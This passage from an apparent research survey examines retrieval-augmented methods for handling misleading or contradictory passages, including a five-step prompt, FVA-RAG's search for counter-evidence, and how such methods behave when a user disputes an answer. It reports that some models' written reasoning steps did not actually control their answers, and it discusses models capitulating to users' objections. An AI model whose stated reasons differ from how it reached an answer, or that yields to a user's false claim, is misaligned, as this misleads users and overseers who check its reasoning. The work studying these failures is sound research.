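The plain instruction produced 10.5 of the 15.1 points gained with altered passages. The five steps improved on the instruction most for swapped names (88.0% versus 79.3%) and contradictions (83.2% versus 75.4%). For shifted dates and distracting evidence, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The content of the steps mattered, since a prompt with five empty steps, such as restating the question, scored only 40.1%.

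With original passages, the method lost 17.7 points. A system that used it for every question would therefore be more accurate than standard retrieval only with a very poor document collection, in which more than about 54% of the passages were misleading.

Oddly, the method did better with altered passages than with original ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained other evidence for the right answer, and that the scoring may have accepted some hedged replies. Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly without a passage, so much of the 78.1% probably came from the passages. The test is therefore a better measure of how well a model finds an error in a partly correct text than of how well it keeps to what it memorized when the text is completely false.

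A harder test used 500 questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and the only retrieved text was that misconception. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly with standard retrieval and 62.0% with the five steps. Chen and colleagues did not test Gemini on these questions without retrieved text, so it is unclear how much of the 38% it still got wrong with the five steps was due to the misconception. They also chose the most misleading text they could, so the 15.0% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary searches.

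Step 4 also favors memory, because it checks claims against the model's established knowledge. This works well for claims about arthritis, but the model's knowledge of who runs PayPal may be out of date.

#### Do the written steps control the answer?

If a model shows both answers and explains its choice, users will assume that the explanation is the real reason. To test whether it is, Chen and colleagues inserted the false statement "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's written steps. If the steps determined the answer, accuracy with altered passages should fall.

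On Gemini, it fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the relative change ranged from a 7% loss to a 3% gain. The Claude models' answers did not measurably depend on the steps they had written, even though the five-step prompt had improved all three models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points over standard retrieval.

The drop on Gemini is also hard to interpret because the inserted sentence combines a statement that there is no conflict with a commitment to trust the context. The commitment alone may have caused the drop. A better test would change only the memorized answer in step 2. Until someone runs that test, a model's written reasons are useful mainly because a user can check them against the sources, and they are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

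### Searching for counter-evidence

The methods so far work with the passages that a system already has. If the search returned only pages that agree with a wrong answer, there is no conflict to resolve. Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, has the system look for evidence against its own answer:

1. It searches with the user's question and writes a draft answer.
2. It writes new queries designed to find refutations of that draft, and searches again.
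3. A classifier estimates how likely each new passage is to contradict the draft.
4. If the probability is at least 50% for any passage, the model revises the draft using both sets of passages. Otherwise the draft stands.

For example, the draft said that defibrillation can restart a flatlined heart, as it often does on television. The second search found medical guidelines that recommend CPR instead, and the model corrected its answer.

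Ravishankara tested the system with GPT-4o on 817 questions about common misconceptions. All searches used one of two stored collections of web text, the second containing more counter-evidence. He compared the system with prompted versions of Self-RAG, in which the model reviews its own evidence and answer, and CRAG, which can search again when the evidence looks inadequate.

| Method | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection |
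|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG (prompted version) | 71.11% | 72.22% |
| CRAG (prompted version) | 71.36% | 73.93% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.80% | 80.05% |

FVA-RAG overturned its draft on 24.5% of the questions with the first collection and 29.3% with the second. That was 39 more drafts, but it got only two more questions right. It also did not outperform the other methods on every question. With the second collection, it correctly answered 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but missed 60 that Self-RAG got right.

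These 60 regressions were counted by comparing two systems, not by comparing each draft with its revision, so they are not necessarily capitulations. The results omit the drafts' accuracy, so they cannot show how often the system abandoned a right answer, which is needed to assess truth-tracking. Two other limitations are that GPT-4o judged the answers and that the comparison lacks a version that kept every draft.

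The choice of questions also favors the method, because a popular misconception usually has a published refutation that a search can find. In the bridge example, a search for evidence against 1932 could find the hoax that gives 1951, and one clear contradiction is enough to trigger a revision. The model may still reject the hoax when it writes the new answer, but it is prompted to acknowledge that the evidence has invalidated the draft. Ravishankara did not test the system with false counter-evidence against a correct draft. A safer version would search equally hard for evidence on both sides and compare its quality.

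### Using these methods in a dispute

None of these experiments had a user object to the model's answer. Ravishankara uses "sycophancy" for a different problem, in which a search returns pages that agree with a false premise in the question. For each method, the table shows what kinds of passage researchers have used to test it and one way an objection could affect it.

| Method | Right and wrong passages | Possible effect of an objection |
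|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD | Both, in Pham and Tran's tests | The method may amplify the user's claim |
| JuICE | False text only, which some tests scored as right | Somebody must decide whether to steer towards the user's claim |
| Situated faithfulness | Both | The model's confidence in its own answer may fall |
| Pham and Tran's system | Both | The user's claim needs a prior of its own |
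| Context-Driven Decomposition | Both | The user's claim becomes a third answer to compare |
| FVA-RAG | Ordinary search results, not separated | The objection suggests what to search for |

Context-aware decoding amplifies the difference between a run with the context and a run without it, so its effect in a dispute depends on which runs include the user's objection. Suppose the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.8, a user's insistence on 1934 lowers this to 0.5, and a page supporting 1932 raises it back to 0.8. If the second run leaves out both the objection and the page, the two runs give the same probabilities and 1932 stays at 0.8. If both runs include the objection and only the first includes the page, the method amplifies only the page's effect, and an exponent of 1 raises 1932 to about 0.94. The objection should therefore go into both runs, or the method will treat the user's words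 as part of the evidence it is meant to strengthen.

Confidence-based methods are affected by when they measure confidence, because a model can overreact to contrary advice, as Gemma 3 12B did. If a system measures confidence only after the user objects, the measurement will include any overreaction, and the system might accept a wrong retrieved page because the objection had lowered the model's confidence. Measuring confidence before the objection avoids this and lets the system account for the objection separately.

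Pham and Tran's approach suggests that a system could give the user's claim its own prior, based on how often users are right when they reject that kind of answer. A developer would have to measure this rate by checking a sample of real disputes.
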